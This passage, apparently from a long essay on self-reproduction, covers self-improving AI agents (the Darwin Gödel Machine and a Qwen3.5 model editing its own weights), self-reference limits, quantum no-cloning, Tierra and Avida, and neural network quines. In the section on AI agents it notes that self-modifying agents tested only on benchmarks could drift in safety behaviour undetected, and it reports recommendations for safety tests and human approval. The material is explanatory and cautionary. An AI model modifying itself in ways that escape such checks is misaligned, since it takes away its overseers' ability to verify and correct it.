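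After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

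Here, unlike in the Gödel machine, the parent remains in the archive after it produces a successor, so the number of agents grows. The only strict condition for joining the archive is the ability to edit code, without which an agent could not produce offspring. An agent can join even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended its lineage before it appeared.

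Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which only the first agent made changes, and progress soon slowed. Another version, which kept only the latest working agent, also did worse because one bad change made all later changes harder. These comparisons support the claim that the agents had inherited an improved ability both to make successors and to solve test problems.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model serves as the machinery, because it interprets the prompts and determines what the agent does. No agent in the archive reproduces the model. Taylor pointed out that in Tierra, which has the same arrangement, the way programs are interpreted can't evolve because programs don't inherit their interpreter. The Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive is also fixed.

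Still, the inherited part did not depend on one particular model. The SWE-bench agents had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best evolved agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. People who identify the agent with its scaffold will say that the same agent got a new model, while those who identify it with the model will say that a different agent used the same tools.

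According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two later systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also change the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that Gödel Agent does this by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs. Until the agent saves such a change, it exists only in the running program, and a text copy made from the original files would not include it. The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that solves few problems can therefore be valuable because its descendants solve many.

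### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a language model change its own weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept its model's weights frozen. They gave Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. It could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the results. The software blocked every form of training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

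In one session, the model noticed that most of its lost answers were unfinished, not wrong. It compared its internal activity on 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones and found a direction, u, along which they differed. Then it changed two matrices in one layer by the rule

```
W  ←  W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W
```

This reduces by 5% whatever the matrix W contributes along u. The edited model solved 58.3% of 490 new problems, compared with 57.2% before.

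A second set of eight sessions added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model submitted its edit in three sessions and withdrew it in five. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. The edit from the second session reached 61.3%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that the edit from the first session gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

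Fan and colleagues correctly report that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights. The model from the eighth session is therefore not a descendant of the one from the second, and none of the edited models went on to edit itself. The experiment produced three direct successors of one model, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produced many generations. This is good evidence that a model can make a better successor, but it doesn't show that the successor would be better at making the next one.

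The parent model also keeps its original weights throughout a session, and its edits affect only the test runs it requests. When it finishes, the successor gets the new weights but not the conversation in which the parent worked them out. Each successor is therefore an altered copy of the parent's text, if weights count as text, and starts with none of the parent's running state.

The model's size made a large difference. The smallest version, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The 4-billion-weight version made edits that ruined its answers, then withdrew them at the end. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. A model with zero accuracy could hardly have edited a successor, much as a random change in the description of von Neumann's constructor leaves the next generation unable to reproduce.

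Another experiment separates function from text unusually well. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, found the matrix, where the largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size. It capped all extreme values in that matrix and 19 others at 15 times the typical size.

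The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, against 58.5% for the original model. On six sets of image problems not used in the repair, it recovered 83% of the original's accuracy. Yet the new values in the damaged rows did not correlate with the lost ones. Anyone who requires an exact copy of the weights would have to reject the result, but someone who requires only the function could accept it as a partial success.

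The four designs differ in what they allow to change and in how they test a successor:

| Design | What may change | What stays fixed | What a successor must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function | The hardware and its reserved storage | A proof that switching has higher utility, by the present utility function |
| Tiling agent | The text, the memory and the methods of finding actions | The goal and the standard of proof | A proof that building the successor leads to the goal |
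| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | The language model, the archive and the choice of parents | A test that it runs and can still edit code |
| Qwen3.5 editing its weights | Most of the weights | The first and last layers, and the software that runs the session | Tests on practice problems, after which the model decides |

Only the two theoretical designs refer to the agent's goals. The two experiments measure performance on programming or mathematics, so a successor could pass even if its other behaviour had changed undetected. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses a property people want, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-made model for safety and having a person approve it before use.

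## Whether a machine can make a complete copy of its own state

A successor that only has to keep its parent's function can start without any of the parent's running state, as the edited versions of Qwen3.5 did. If the successor must also have that state, the question is whether a machine can copy all of its own state, including the part that is doing the copying.

### A map of England drawn in England

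The philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the difficulty in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay from around 1900. In his example, someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws a map of England on it that is exact down to the smallest marking. The map is now one of the markings on England's surface, so it has to show itself. The small map inside it has to contain a smaller one, and so on without end. According to Royce, an observer who found a last map, with no map inside it, would know that the map-maker had failed.

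Such a map is possible only if the ground can be divided forever. On real ground, if each map is a tenth as wide as the one before, the sixteenth is smaller than an atom.

The idea of something containing a complete copy of itself isn't contradictory. Royce quotes the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who called a collection infinite if one can match its members one to one with those of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite by this definition, since one can match 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, using only the even numbers. A set of five coins is finite because one can't match all five one to one with only four of them. Only something infinite can contain a perfect map of itself, so a computer, whose memory is finite, cannot.

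*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) applied the regress to an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai models its world as a grid of nine tiles and itself as the black tile in the middle. A tile with three possible shades could never carry out Cai's computations, so the model leaves out nearly everything about Cai. The footnote that the LessWrong commenters argued over was about this omission.

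People have raised the same objection against self-reproducing machines. *Theoretical Background*, part of a NASA study of self-replicating factories, lists several versions. In one, a machine that has no description of itself must inspect itself to get one, but the part that does the inspecting can't inspect itself. The study's short answer is that a machine can have several inspecting organs that examine one another.

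### Counting the states

A machine with n bits of storage can be in 2^n states. Suppose it keeps a record of its own state in m of those bits and needs the other w = n − m bits for its work. The record can take only 2^m forms, so each form has to stand for 2^w states on average. For example, a machine with eight bits, four of them for the record, has 256 states but only 16 possible records. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new bits are part of the state too.

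This rules out a record that is complete whatever state the machine is in, but a record can still be complete in some states. Suppose the four working bits happen to match the four record bits, and whoever reads the record knows that they match. The record 1010 then stands for the whole state, 1010 1010. A machine in that state contains a correct and complete description of itself, and no regress follows.

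But under any fixed rule for reading records, each record describes only one full state, so at most 2^m of the 2^n states can contain a correct record of themselves. That is at most 16 of the 256 states in the example, and at most one state in 2^1000 with 1,000 working bits. Even in those states, the machine can't change its working bits freely. If it changes the last one to do some work, the state becomes 1010 1011 and the record is wrong.

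A quine is one of these exceptions, because its programmer wrote it so that its string determines the rest of its text. Nobody arranges a running machine's state this way. The state fills up with whatever the user types or the camera records, so one half of the memory won't necessarily determine the other.

In practice, most computers have memory to spare. A machine that uses one gigabyte out of sixteen can store a snapshot of that gigabyte in the unused part. The snapshot correctly describes the machine as it was before the snapshot was stored.

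### A board, a mirror and a roving inspector

The limit on space does not apply if the copy is outside the machine. The robot in *Machine Self-Reference* reads its own program in a mirror and draws it on a board, so it needs no room inside itself for the drawing, and Case makes the board expandable. An artificial agent could likewise build a full replica of itself next to itself and consult it like a reference book, although the replica would not be in the agent's own memory.

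Case's robot also does its intermediate calculations on the board, so the notes there are part of its running state, just as the contents of a tape are part of a Turing machine's. To copy these notes too, the robot would have to draw the board on the board itself, and Royce's problem would return. To avoid this, it needs a second board that it uses only for the copy.

*Theoretical Background* describes two ways for a machine to get a description of the parts it can't inspect. For one of them, Lee and Thatcher, who worked on automata theory in the 1960s, designed a machine with a partial description of itself built into its circuits. When the machine activates these circuits, they output a description of everything except themselves. The circuits are simple enough that the machine can infer their structure from that description, much as a quine rebuilds the rest of its text from its string.

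Laing's machine, from the 1970s, starts without a description of itself. It builds a small, partly independent analyser that travels over the machine, identifies each component and sends back the results, which the machine uses to build a duplicate. This wouldn't work in von Neumann's cellular automaton, where a machine has no general way to read the state of a cell it comes across, so Laing had to assume a different kind of world. The analyser may also disturb the parts it examines and have to restore them.

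With this method, a machine can have two descriptions of itself, one stored and one obtained by inspection. The stored one may be out of date. According to the study, a machine could compare the two to find its own faults, and could build offspring from either. Offspring built from the inspected description would inherit any changes the parent had undergone, as a snapshot copy does.

Laing's analyser inspects every part, but not all at the same time. This doesn't matter for girders and wires, which stay where they are. But if parts change during the inspection, the duplicate may combine the beginning of one state with the end of another.

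### Simulating oneself from the start

A program might try to calculate its present state without inspecting anything. One of the LessWrong commenters suggested that it could simulate itself from step 0, using a log of any inputs and its own text, which it can obtain by the recursion theorem.

The simulation never catches up. Suppose that the program starts simulating itself at step 100, and that each simulated step takes ten real ones. At step t, the simulation has reached step

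```
(t − 100) / 10
```

At step 1,100, the simulated program reaches step 100, where the real program began simulating, so it starts running a simulation too. At step 11,100, the simulated program reaches step 1,100, and the simulation inside it reaches step 100. Royce's maps within maps appear again, but one at a time, after longer and longer waits. Meanwhile, the gap between the real program and its simulation grows from 1,000 steps to 10,000. Even if each simulated step took only one real step, the simulation would stay 100 steps behind forever.

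The simulation also needs space for the state it is simulating. A program whose memory was full at step 100 has no room for a second copy of that memory.

Shortcuts exist for some programs, but no shortcut works for every program. The counter's value after a million presses of Enter can be worked out without simulating them. But suppose a routine could always predict whether the program that called it would print 0 or 1 next. A programmer could then write a program that calls the routine and prints the other digit, which would make the prediction wrong.

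A program can completely and accurately describe a future state of its memory if it then brings that state about. For example, it can print that its memory will soon contain only zeros, and then erase everything, including itself.

### Looking at a live state and at a frozen one

The remaining method is to read the state directly. In 2013 the computer scientist Bas Steunebrink described a system for this, called Sleight, to Muehlhauser in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight translates programs written in the language Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software. While running, a program in Sleight can read and change the virtual machine's registers, including the call stack and every variable. Code is also stored in variables, so the program can read both its text and its running state.

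Steunebrink distinguishes two kinds of inspection. An agent may access its actual registers as they change, or it may request a snapshot and study that.

A program that inspects its own state while running changes that state. Suppose a program has three entries on its call stack and calls a routine to list them. The call adds a fourth entry, where the routine stores its position in the list. That position changes with each entry the routine reads, so its record of the fourth entry is out of date by the time it moves on.

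Inspecting another process while it runs can also produce a wrong record. Suppose a process moves points between two accounts that always total ten, and the accounts now hold 7 and 3. An inspector reads the 7. The process then moves two points from the first account to the second, leaving 5 and 5, and the inspector reads the second 5. The inspector has recorded 7 and 5, which total twelve, though the process was never in that state.

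Sleight normally stops the process first. Steunebrink divided the machine's operation into extremely small blocks and allowed an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second. He compared this design with a machine that can adjust its own registers without restriction, but only at two o'clock every night.

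Live inspection needs only a small change. Sleight interrupts the process, saves a pointer to its state and immediately resumes it, so following the pointer shows the state as it changes. Steunebrink likened this to watching a very detailed scan of your own brain while being able to rewire it. It isn't clear that this is useful. He asked whether the extreme case, in which a program probes its own call stack, was "a powerful ability, or merely dangerous and stupid".

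The same regress arises when a program inspects the interpreter running it, because that interpreter also runs on something. Some languages of the 1980s, such as 3-Lisp, handled this with a "reflective tower", in which each interpreter runs on another one level up. To inspect its interpreter's state, a program moves up a level. The tower has no top in theory, but in practice it ends in an interpreter whose state nobody can examine. Steunebrink accepted this limit, arguing that if there were always more hidden state to expose, the meaning of the machine's operations would be circular or have no foundation.

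Sleight uses only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states called the metacontinuation, which earlier researchers had invented. To go up a floor, the interpreter takes a saved state off the stack and continues from it. To go down, it puts its current state on the stack. Steunebrink called the result a "reflective bungalow". The saved states contain everything that a Sleight program can refer to, but not the registers of the computer it runs on.

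A frozen state is consistent, unlike the record of 7 and 5, but it is out of date. Although the stopped process stays the same while the inspector reads it, the inspector itself is running, so the state of the machine as a whole has already changed. Theorem-proving programs normally rely on their data staying the same during a proof, and Steunebrink noted that this fails when the data include the program's own changing state. He was building Sleight to run a Gödel machine, which is designed to handle this by attaching a time to every fact it reads from its own storage. With fork(), the operating system handles the problem from outside the process by treating the copy as taken at a single instant.

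### Wigner's argument from quantum theory

So far the state has consisted of bits, which a machine can read without altering them. Reading a quantum state, however, can alter it. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that, under quantum laws, it is "infinitely unlikely" that anything reproduces itself. *Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) sets out his argument and rejects it.

A quantum state is a list of numbers, called its components. A law of motion turns the list for one moment into the list for a later one. Wigner divided the world into the parent, the material that will become the offspring, and the material that will become waste. He then asked how many of all conceivable laws would turn these into two organisms and some waste.

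The strictest version requires the offspring to be in exactly the parent's state:

```
S(v ⊗ w) = v ⊗ v ⊗ r
```

Here S is the law, v is the state of the parent, w is the initial state of everything else, and r is the final state of the waste. The sign ⊗ combines the states of separate things by multiplying each component of one by each component of the other. If v has N components and r has R, then w has NR. The right-hand side has N²R components, each of which gives an equation. The components of v, w and r are the unknowns, and there are N + NR + R of them. With N = R = 10, there are 1,000 equations for 120 unknowns, so a law picked at random will almost never have a solution.

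Wigner also considered an organism that can be in any of a range of states. The proportion of suitable laws still shrinks to zero as that range becomes small compared with all possible states. He concluded that life must depend on "biotonic" laws, made to suit it, in addition to known physics.

An early reply came from Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, who objected that living things don't copy themselves directly. DNA has two strands, A and B, and each serves as a mould for the other. Write p(A; B) for the probability that A produces B. The probability that A produces another A by way of some intermediate molecule is then

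```
p(A; B; A) = Σ_B p(A; B) · p(B; A)
```

The sum is over all possible molecules B, nearly all of which contribute almost nothing. But if one of them fits A as a mould fits a casting, both of its probabilities are close to one, and so is the sum. Photographers use the same method when they make prints from a negative.

Fong added that offspring needn't be exact copies, since many changes to a gene don't affect the working parts of the protein it encodes. Simpler counterexamples include the chain reaction in uranium, where splitting nuclei release neutrons that split further nuclei, so the number of neutrons grows exponentially under ordinary physical laws.

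Fong took it as a known fact that some molecules act as moulds. That is enough to answer the claim that known physics excludes reproduction, though it doesn't explain why the laws of physics permit such molecules. Wigner's calculation is about a law drawn at random, which the actual laws of physics need not resemble.

### A universal constructor for quantum states

Under quantum theory, a machine can copy either of two different states only if a measurement can always tell them apart. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem. Any two states have an overlap, x, whose size is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are the same. The laws of motion never change this overlap. Suppose that a machine could copy either state onto blank material. The overlap would be x before copying and x² afterwards, because there would then be two of each state. So x = x², which means that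 x is 0 or 1. Since the states are different, x must be 0.

The theorem is harmless to ordinary computers. The memory contents 0101 and 0111 are perfectly distinguishable, so a machine can copy both.

Pati and Braunstein, in *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor* (2003), asked whether a machine could do better if it had a full description of the state, as von Neumann's constructor does. Their machine starts with a state and a program for building that state. It has to produce a second state and a second program, so that the offspring can continue. Let x be the overlap between two such states, p the overlap between their programs, and c the overlap between the conditions in which the machine's control unit ends up. Since the law of motion preserves overlaps,

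```
x · p = x² · p² · c
```

None of these numbers can be larger than 1 in size. For two different states, the equation therefore holds only if x or p is 0. There are two possibilities:

- If x = 0, the states are perfectly distinguishable and the programs can be anything. This is von Neumann's case, and a finite machine can manage it.
- If x is not 0, the programs must be perfectly distinguishable. Eight overlapping states need eight such programs, for which three qubits (quantum bits) are enough. But even a single qubit has infinitely many overlapping states, so a machine that could copy all of them would need an infinite store of programs and an infinite supply of blank material to copy them onto.

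Pati and Braunstein proved that no quantum machine with finite resources can copy every possible state, along with the program for building it, without sometimes failing. They found this surprising, because someone who knows a state completely can build another one. The difficulty is that the machine must also copy the program. They showed that a machine could still succeed some of the time.

Pati and Braunstein's proof is sound, but they drew a much wider conclusion from it, that a quantum-mechanical organism can't replicate itself. Their own result allows organisms to replicate if they use distinguishable states, and Pati and Braunstein accept that DNA uses such states.

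The theorem matters more for snapshot copies. A quantum computer halfway through a calculation is usually in a state that overlaps with others it might have been in, so no device can duplicate that state without a description of it. This is the one setting where a text copy can reproduce a state that a snapshot can't, because a second computer running the same program with the same input will reach the same state unless measurements with random results occur on the way.

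### Marletto's copyable recipe

Marletto replies to Wigner and to Pati and Braunstein with constructor theory, which describes physics by stating which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A transformation is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could carry it out again and again.

Marletto considers it too strict to require that the offspring be in one exact quantum state. A great many states share the property of being a bacterium, and the offspring only needs to have that property. If every offspring had to be in its parent's exact state, nothing could evolve.

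This doesn't yet answer Wigner's argument about a range of states. Marletto objects that the argument would rule out every kind of specialised construction, including building cars in factories. Wigner assumed that a law under which organisms reproduce must contain the organism's design. Marletto argues that the laws need only provide simple steps that serve many purposes, such as small molecules snapping into place on a catalyst. A recipe within the organism can determine the order of the steps.

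Self-reproduction then follows von Neumann's scheme. The recipe is the description, and the machinery is a "vehicle" that contains the copier and the constructor.

Marletto argues that under laws that contain no designs, accurate reproduction requires a recipe. Every machine makes mistakes and wears out, so the process must correct errors, and to do that it needs a standard to compare the result with, which the recipe provides. A scanner that reproduced a bacterium point by point would have no such standard, so it couldn't distinguish damage from parts of the design. The recipe must be digital, because if every intermediate value were allowed, errors couldn't be identified.

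Marletto gives a model to show that quantum theory permits all this. The recipe is a row of qubits, each either 0 or 1. The copier uses the controlled NOT, a standard operation that flips a target qubit if the source qubit is 1. If the recipe is 101 and the targets start as 000, they end as 101. A second operation builds whichever vehicle the recipe specifies. The no-cloning theorem doesn't apply to the recipes, because recipes for different vehicles are perfectly distinguishable, and nothing in the model copies the vehicle's exact state.

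I think this settles the question about organisms. It doesn't affect Pati and Braunstein's equation, because Marletto's self-reproducer works without trying to copy its entire state.

### The tests proposed in 2026

*Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, June 2026) suggests in general terms how experiments might bear on this account of life, and leaves the detailed designs to others.

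The main proposal concerns knowledge, here meaning information that can cause itself to persist. Researchers would expose living or artificial systems to heat, radiation, chemical disturbance or noisy signals, measure how fast each system deteriorates (for example, by how accurately it replicates or how long it lasts), and estimate how much knowledge it contains. The conjecture is that systems that deteriorate more slowly under noise must contain more knowledge.

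The difficulty is in estimating a system's knowledge. One suggested measure is its capacity to correct errors. But a system that corrects more errors will deteriorate more slowly anyway, so a correlation between error correction and slower deterioration would do little to test constructor theory. Another suggested measure, the amount of information needed to reproduce the system's maintenance processes, would make a fairer test.

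Another proposal is to study life that isn't based on DNA and see whether it depends on the same principles. If an organism reproduced accurately from simple materials without a digital recipe, Marletto's argument that a recipe is necessary would be wrong. Marletto and colleagues also suggest using programmable cells or tiny robots to look for a threshold between machines that can build a few things and machines that can build anything physically possible.

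### Which complete copies are possible

Whether a machine can make a complete copy of its own exact state depends on where the copy is, when it has to be accurate, and what kind of state is being copied. None of the proposed experiments would change what a machine can do with that state.

| Copy | Possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A complete record of the present state, kept inside the machine, whatever that state may be | No | There are fewer records than states |
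| An exact duplicate of an unknown quantum state | No, not even from outside | Copying would change the overlap between states |
| The program text, produced by the program itself | Yes | Part of the text can determine the rest |
| The running state of a digital machine, copied from outside | Yes | The copier has its own storage and can stop the machine while it works |
| A machine's record of its own earlier state | Yes, with a delay | The machine needs spare memory, and either a snapshot or a log of its inputs |

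Despite the delay, a copy can still meet the snapshot criterion for an earlier moment, as a program restarted from a checkpoint does. But a working machine can't have a complete account of itself that is always up to date.

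## Why replicators leave part of their state out

Most replicators, living or artificial, copy a text or a description. They don't pass on even an out-of-date copy of their running state, so the offspring starts from the beginning.

One reason, which Taylor quotes from von Neumann, is that a description is "quasi-quiescent", meaning that it stays the same while something reads it, whereas the machine it describes is "live and reactive". But a frozen snapshot also stays the same, so there must be other reasons for leaving the state out.

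### Starting in the middle of the parent's work

While a program is copying itself, most of its running state concerns the copying. Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Tom Ray began in 1990, can illustrate what would happen if offspring inherited that state. Its memory, the "soup", contains many programs that copy themselves. Each has a virtual processor with registers, a stack and an instruction pointer (also called a program counter).

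Ray (1995), in *The Tierran Ancestor*, describes the program that starts a run. It has 80 instructions and works as follows.

1. It searches the soup for the markers at its own start and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
2. It asks for a free block of that size.
3. It copies its instructions into the block, one at a time.
4. It executes DIVIDE. The mother can no longer write to the block, and the daughter gets an instruction pointer of its own.
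5. It goes back to step 2.

Suppose the mother occupies addresses 1000 to 1079, the daughter's block runs from 1080 to 1159, and the mother has copied 40 instructions. Its registers hold the address of the next instruction to copy (1040), the address to copy it to (1120), and the number of instructions left (40). If the daughter later started with those values, at that place in the copying loop, it would first copy the second half of its mother's text over the second half of its own. Then it would execute DIVIDE without having a daughter to release. In Tierra this would mostly waste time, because an instruction that fails does nothing and the program moves on. In other programs, copied state can do more harm, as with the forked child that waits forever for a lock.

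Tierra avoids the problem by starting the daughter outside the loop, though it still copies some of the mother's other state. Ray (1998), in *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator*, describes three later instruction sets in which DIVIDE copies the mother's registers to the daughter but not the stack. The mother also sets where in the daughter's text the daughter starts. If the daughter starts at the beginning, it first measures itself, and the results replace the values it inherited.

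Avida, a later system, carries over less of the parent's state. Ofria and Wilke (2004), in *Avida*, present it as a platform for experiments with programs that copy themselves and evolve. Michigan State University's source file *cHardwareCPU.cc* defines its virtual processor. When an offspring is born, Avida loads the copied text into its memory, sets its registers to zero, empties its stacks and returns its instruction pointer to the start. The code also has an optional "epigenetic" state, which restores saved registers and a saved stack after this reset.

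Tierra and Avida can both copy the running state when the copy is meant to share the parent's work. Later versions of Tierra allow a program to have several processors, which it adds with the *split* instruction (Ray 1997). The instruction duplicates everything in the processor, then doubles one register in both processors and adds one to that register in the new processor. If the register contained 1, the two processors now have 2 and 3. If both split again, the four have 4, 5, 6 and 7, so each can use its number to select its part of the work. Avida's ForkThread similarly copies the current thread's values to a new thread, then gives the new thread its own identity number.

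| Operation | Text | Registers | Stack | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in Tierra (later instruction sets) | Its own copy | The mother's | Not copied | At a place the mother chooses |
| Birth in Avida | Its own copy | Zero | Empty | At the beginning |
| New processor in Tierra | Shared | Copied, with one changed | Copied | Where the original is |
| New thread in Avida | Shared | Copied | Copied | Where the original is |

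Taylor argues that programs in Tierra reproduce as von Neumann's machine does. The instructions in memory are inert until a processor executes them, so they serve as the description, and the behaviour they produce corresponds to the finished machine. Barry McMullin, whom Taylor cites, thought that the programs reproduce by inspecting themselves instead. The two views differ less than they seem, since von Neumann's copier also inspects its tape. On either view, the parent program copies only the inert instructions.

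### Working the state out again

A newborn Tierran program needs its own address and size before it can copy itself. Its parent could have passed on the size, 80 instructions, but the newborn can compute both values from its code and its position in memory.

The ancestor can leave its state out of each offspring only because its text contains markers. A marker is a row of four instructions that do nothing when executed, and a search instruction finds it by looking for the complementary pattern. The ancestor has a marker at each end and a search pattern for each, which together add 16 instructions, a fifth of its text. A mother measures itself only once and keeps the results for all its later offspring.

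The method fails for state that came from outside, such as the counting program's seven presses of Enter.

### Facts that are true only of the parent

The mother's registers also contain the address 1000, where its text begins. The daughter's text begins at 1080, so that address would be wrong for the daughter.

If the daughter skipped the measuring and used the number it inherited, it would copy the 80 instructions that start at 1000, which are its mother's. As long as the two texts are identical, the offspring would be the same either way. But Tierra sometimes flips a bit while a program copies an instruction. If this happened to the daughter's fiftieth instruction, the daughter would run with the change but produce offspring without it. No mutation would last longer than one generation, so the programs could not evolve.

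The problem would get worse after the mother died, because Tierra frees the memory of programs it kills and another program may then occupy it. The daughter would then make copies of an unrelated program, or of parts of two unrelated programs.

Sending the daughter away would immediately have the same effect. Ray (1997) describes, in *divide*, a network version in which a mother can send its daughter to a Tierra soup on another computer, where address 1000 has nothing to do with the mother. The new process number that fork() gives a child is another example, since the old number identifies only the parent.

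### Leaving damage behind

Some of the parent's state is wrong. Tierra is designed to introduce "flaws", which make an instruction's result too large or too small by one. Suppose a flaw changes the result from 80 to 81 when a parent calculates its size by subtraction. The parent never measures itself again, so for the rest of its life it will request blocks of 81 instructions and copy one extra instruction from whatever lies next to it in the soup.

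Each daughter then has a useless instruction at the end. But a daughter measures its own length from its markers, gets 80, and produces offspring of the normal length, so the error in the mother's state doesn't reach its grandchildren. If the daughters had kept the number 81 instead of measuring themselves, they would have passed the error on to their offspring.

People restart computers to clear out accumulated state, and a replicator can leave out part of its state for the same reason. If a server fails to release some of its memory after each request, its memory slowly fills up. A child made by fork() inherits the unreleased memory, while a copy made only from the program's text starts without it, although the copy has the same bug and its memory will eventually fill up too.

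Biologists have long asked why nearly all large animals and plants begin life as a single cell. In the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins compared two imaginary seaweeds. One spreads when pieces of any size break off and grow, and the other releases single cells that each grow into a new plant. Suppose one cell in each plant acquires a harmful mutation and then divides many times. A piece that breaks off the first plant may contain both healthy and mutant cells, and so may the pieces that later break off it. After many generations, such a plant is a mix of cell lines with different harmful mutations. In the second kind, a young plant has the mutation in every cell or in none. If every cell has it, the plant will probably do badly, and natural selection can remove the mutation.

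Dawkins also argued that complicated organs evolve more easily when each generation builds them from scratch. A mutation that acts early in development can change the shape of a whole organ, whereas offspring that start as a broken-off piece of their parent can only modify the organs they already have.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that when growth restarts from a small beginning, one mutation can affect the whole organism. He also used the narrowness of this starting point, or bottleneck, as one measure of how clearly something reproduces. An oak that grows from an acorn began as one cell, so it is clearly a new individual. An aspen trunk that comes up from the roots of an older tree is less clearly one, because it could equally be counted as part of the older tree.

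Both writers focused mainly on what natural selection can act on. Their arguments apply only partly to damage, because a bottleneck discards the old body's injuries but passes on any faults in the founding cell's DNA.

The founding cell also contains more than DNA. An egg has membranes, mitochondria and the molecules that read genes, and DNA can't build anything without them. Many cells also carry epigenetic marks, chemical tags that affect how active a gene is without changing its sequence. Mammals erase most of these marks between generations, but not all. In 1999, Pilar Cubas and colleagues found that such marks on a single gene cause the unusually symmetrical blossoms of one variant of toadflax, a wild flower.

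Even an injury can pass to offspring. The single-celled *Paramecium* swims with rows of tiny hairs, and new rows form in line with the old ones. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported that cells with some rows reversed passed them on for hundreds of generations, though their genes were no different. The cell's surface serves as its own template, much as the parent's machine does under the rule that copies machines directly.

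Cells within a body pass on even more of their state. When a liver cell divides, it produces two liver cells, not two cells that could become any type. Similarly, Tierra and Avida copy the whole running state when they create a new processor within a program, but copy less of it, or none, when they create a new program. What a copy should inherit therefore depends on whether it will work within the same body or program as its parent or start a new one.

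### The cost of copying everything

A processor in the original Tierra contains 17 values: four registers, ten places on the stack, the stack pointer, the instruction pointer and a flag. If the ancestor had to copy these one at a time, as it copies its 80 instructions, copying would take about a fifth longer. The delay would be a disadvantage, though not a fatal one, in a soup where faster copiers leave more offspring.

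Copying the full state is much harder for a neural network that has to output its own weights. Chang and Lipson trained such a network in *Neural Network Quine* (2018) and believed they were the first to try. A network has far more weights than outputs. For example, a last layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights, so the network can't output even that layer's weights all at once.

Chang and Lipson therefore had the network output one weight at a time. The input is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the weight's position, and the output is that weight's value. Giving the position as a plain number wouldn't work as well, because a network tends to produce similar outputs for similar numbers, while neighbouring weights can be very different.

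This solution prevents the network from outputting all of its weights. Suppose the network has to output N weights, so its input list has N entries. If each entry connects to 100 units in the next layer, the input alone has 100 × N connections. To output the weights of all those connections, N would have to be at least 100 × N, which is impossible.

Chang and Lipson avoided this problem by not requiring the network to output the weights of its input connections, which they set to fixed random numbers. The network outputs 20,100 weights, and by the same arithmetic there are about two million exempt connections, so the "quine" outputs roughly one per cent of the numbers it uses. The exemption is easier to defend if a short program can regenerate the random numbers, because an offspring could then rebuild them, although the network itself doesn't contain that program.

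Chang and Lipson measured error by adding up the squared differences between each weight and the network's answer for it. This error was 90.16 before training and 32.10 after 100 passes of the best ordinary training method. They also tried what they call regeneration, which replaces every weight with the network's answer for it. Ten rounds, each combined with one pass of training, reduced the error to 0.86, so a typical answer was off by 0.0065.

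Regeneration on its own quickly led to a network whose weights are all zero. Such a network correctly outputs zero for every one of its weights, so it copies itself perfectly, just as an empty program does by printing nothing. Chang and Lipson concluded that a self-copying network needs another task to prevent this outcome.

Chang and Lipson trained a second network both to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It got 90.41% of the test images right, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on the images. The self-copying network therefore made more than two and a half times as many mistakes, though Chang and Lipson call the figures comparable. After the first few passes, training improved its digit recognition at the expense of its predictions of its own weights, and with longer training those predictions became wildly wrong.

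Chang and Lipson compare this to animals that must divide their resources between survival and reproduction. The comparison is suggestive, but the result comes from one small network and one choice of how much each task should count. The trade-off also arises because the network has to store a description of its weights in those same weights. An ordinary program can copy a file of weights without reducing the network's performance.

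*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes a different criticism of network quines, that they depend on outside machinery for training and copying but don't reproduce it. The paper's own programs contain the information needed to build the mechanism that produced them. As these programs multiplied under natural selection, they needed less time to learn a given task. This design shifts work from copying to learning, because a parent passes on a way of getting a trained network and each offspring has to repeat some of the training.

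### A test for harmless omission

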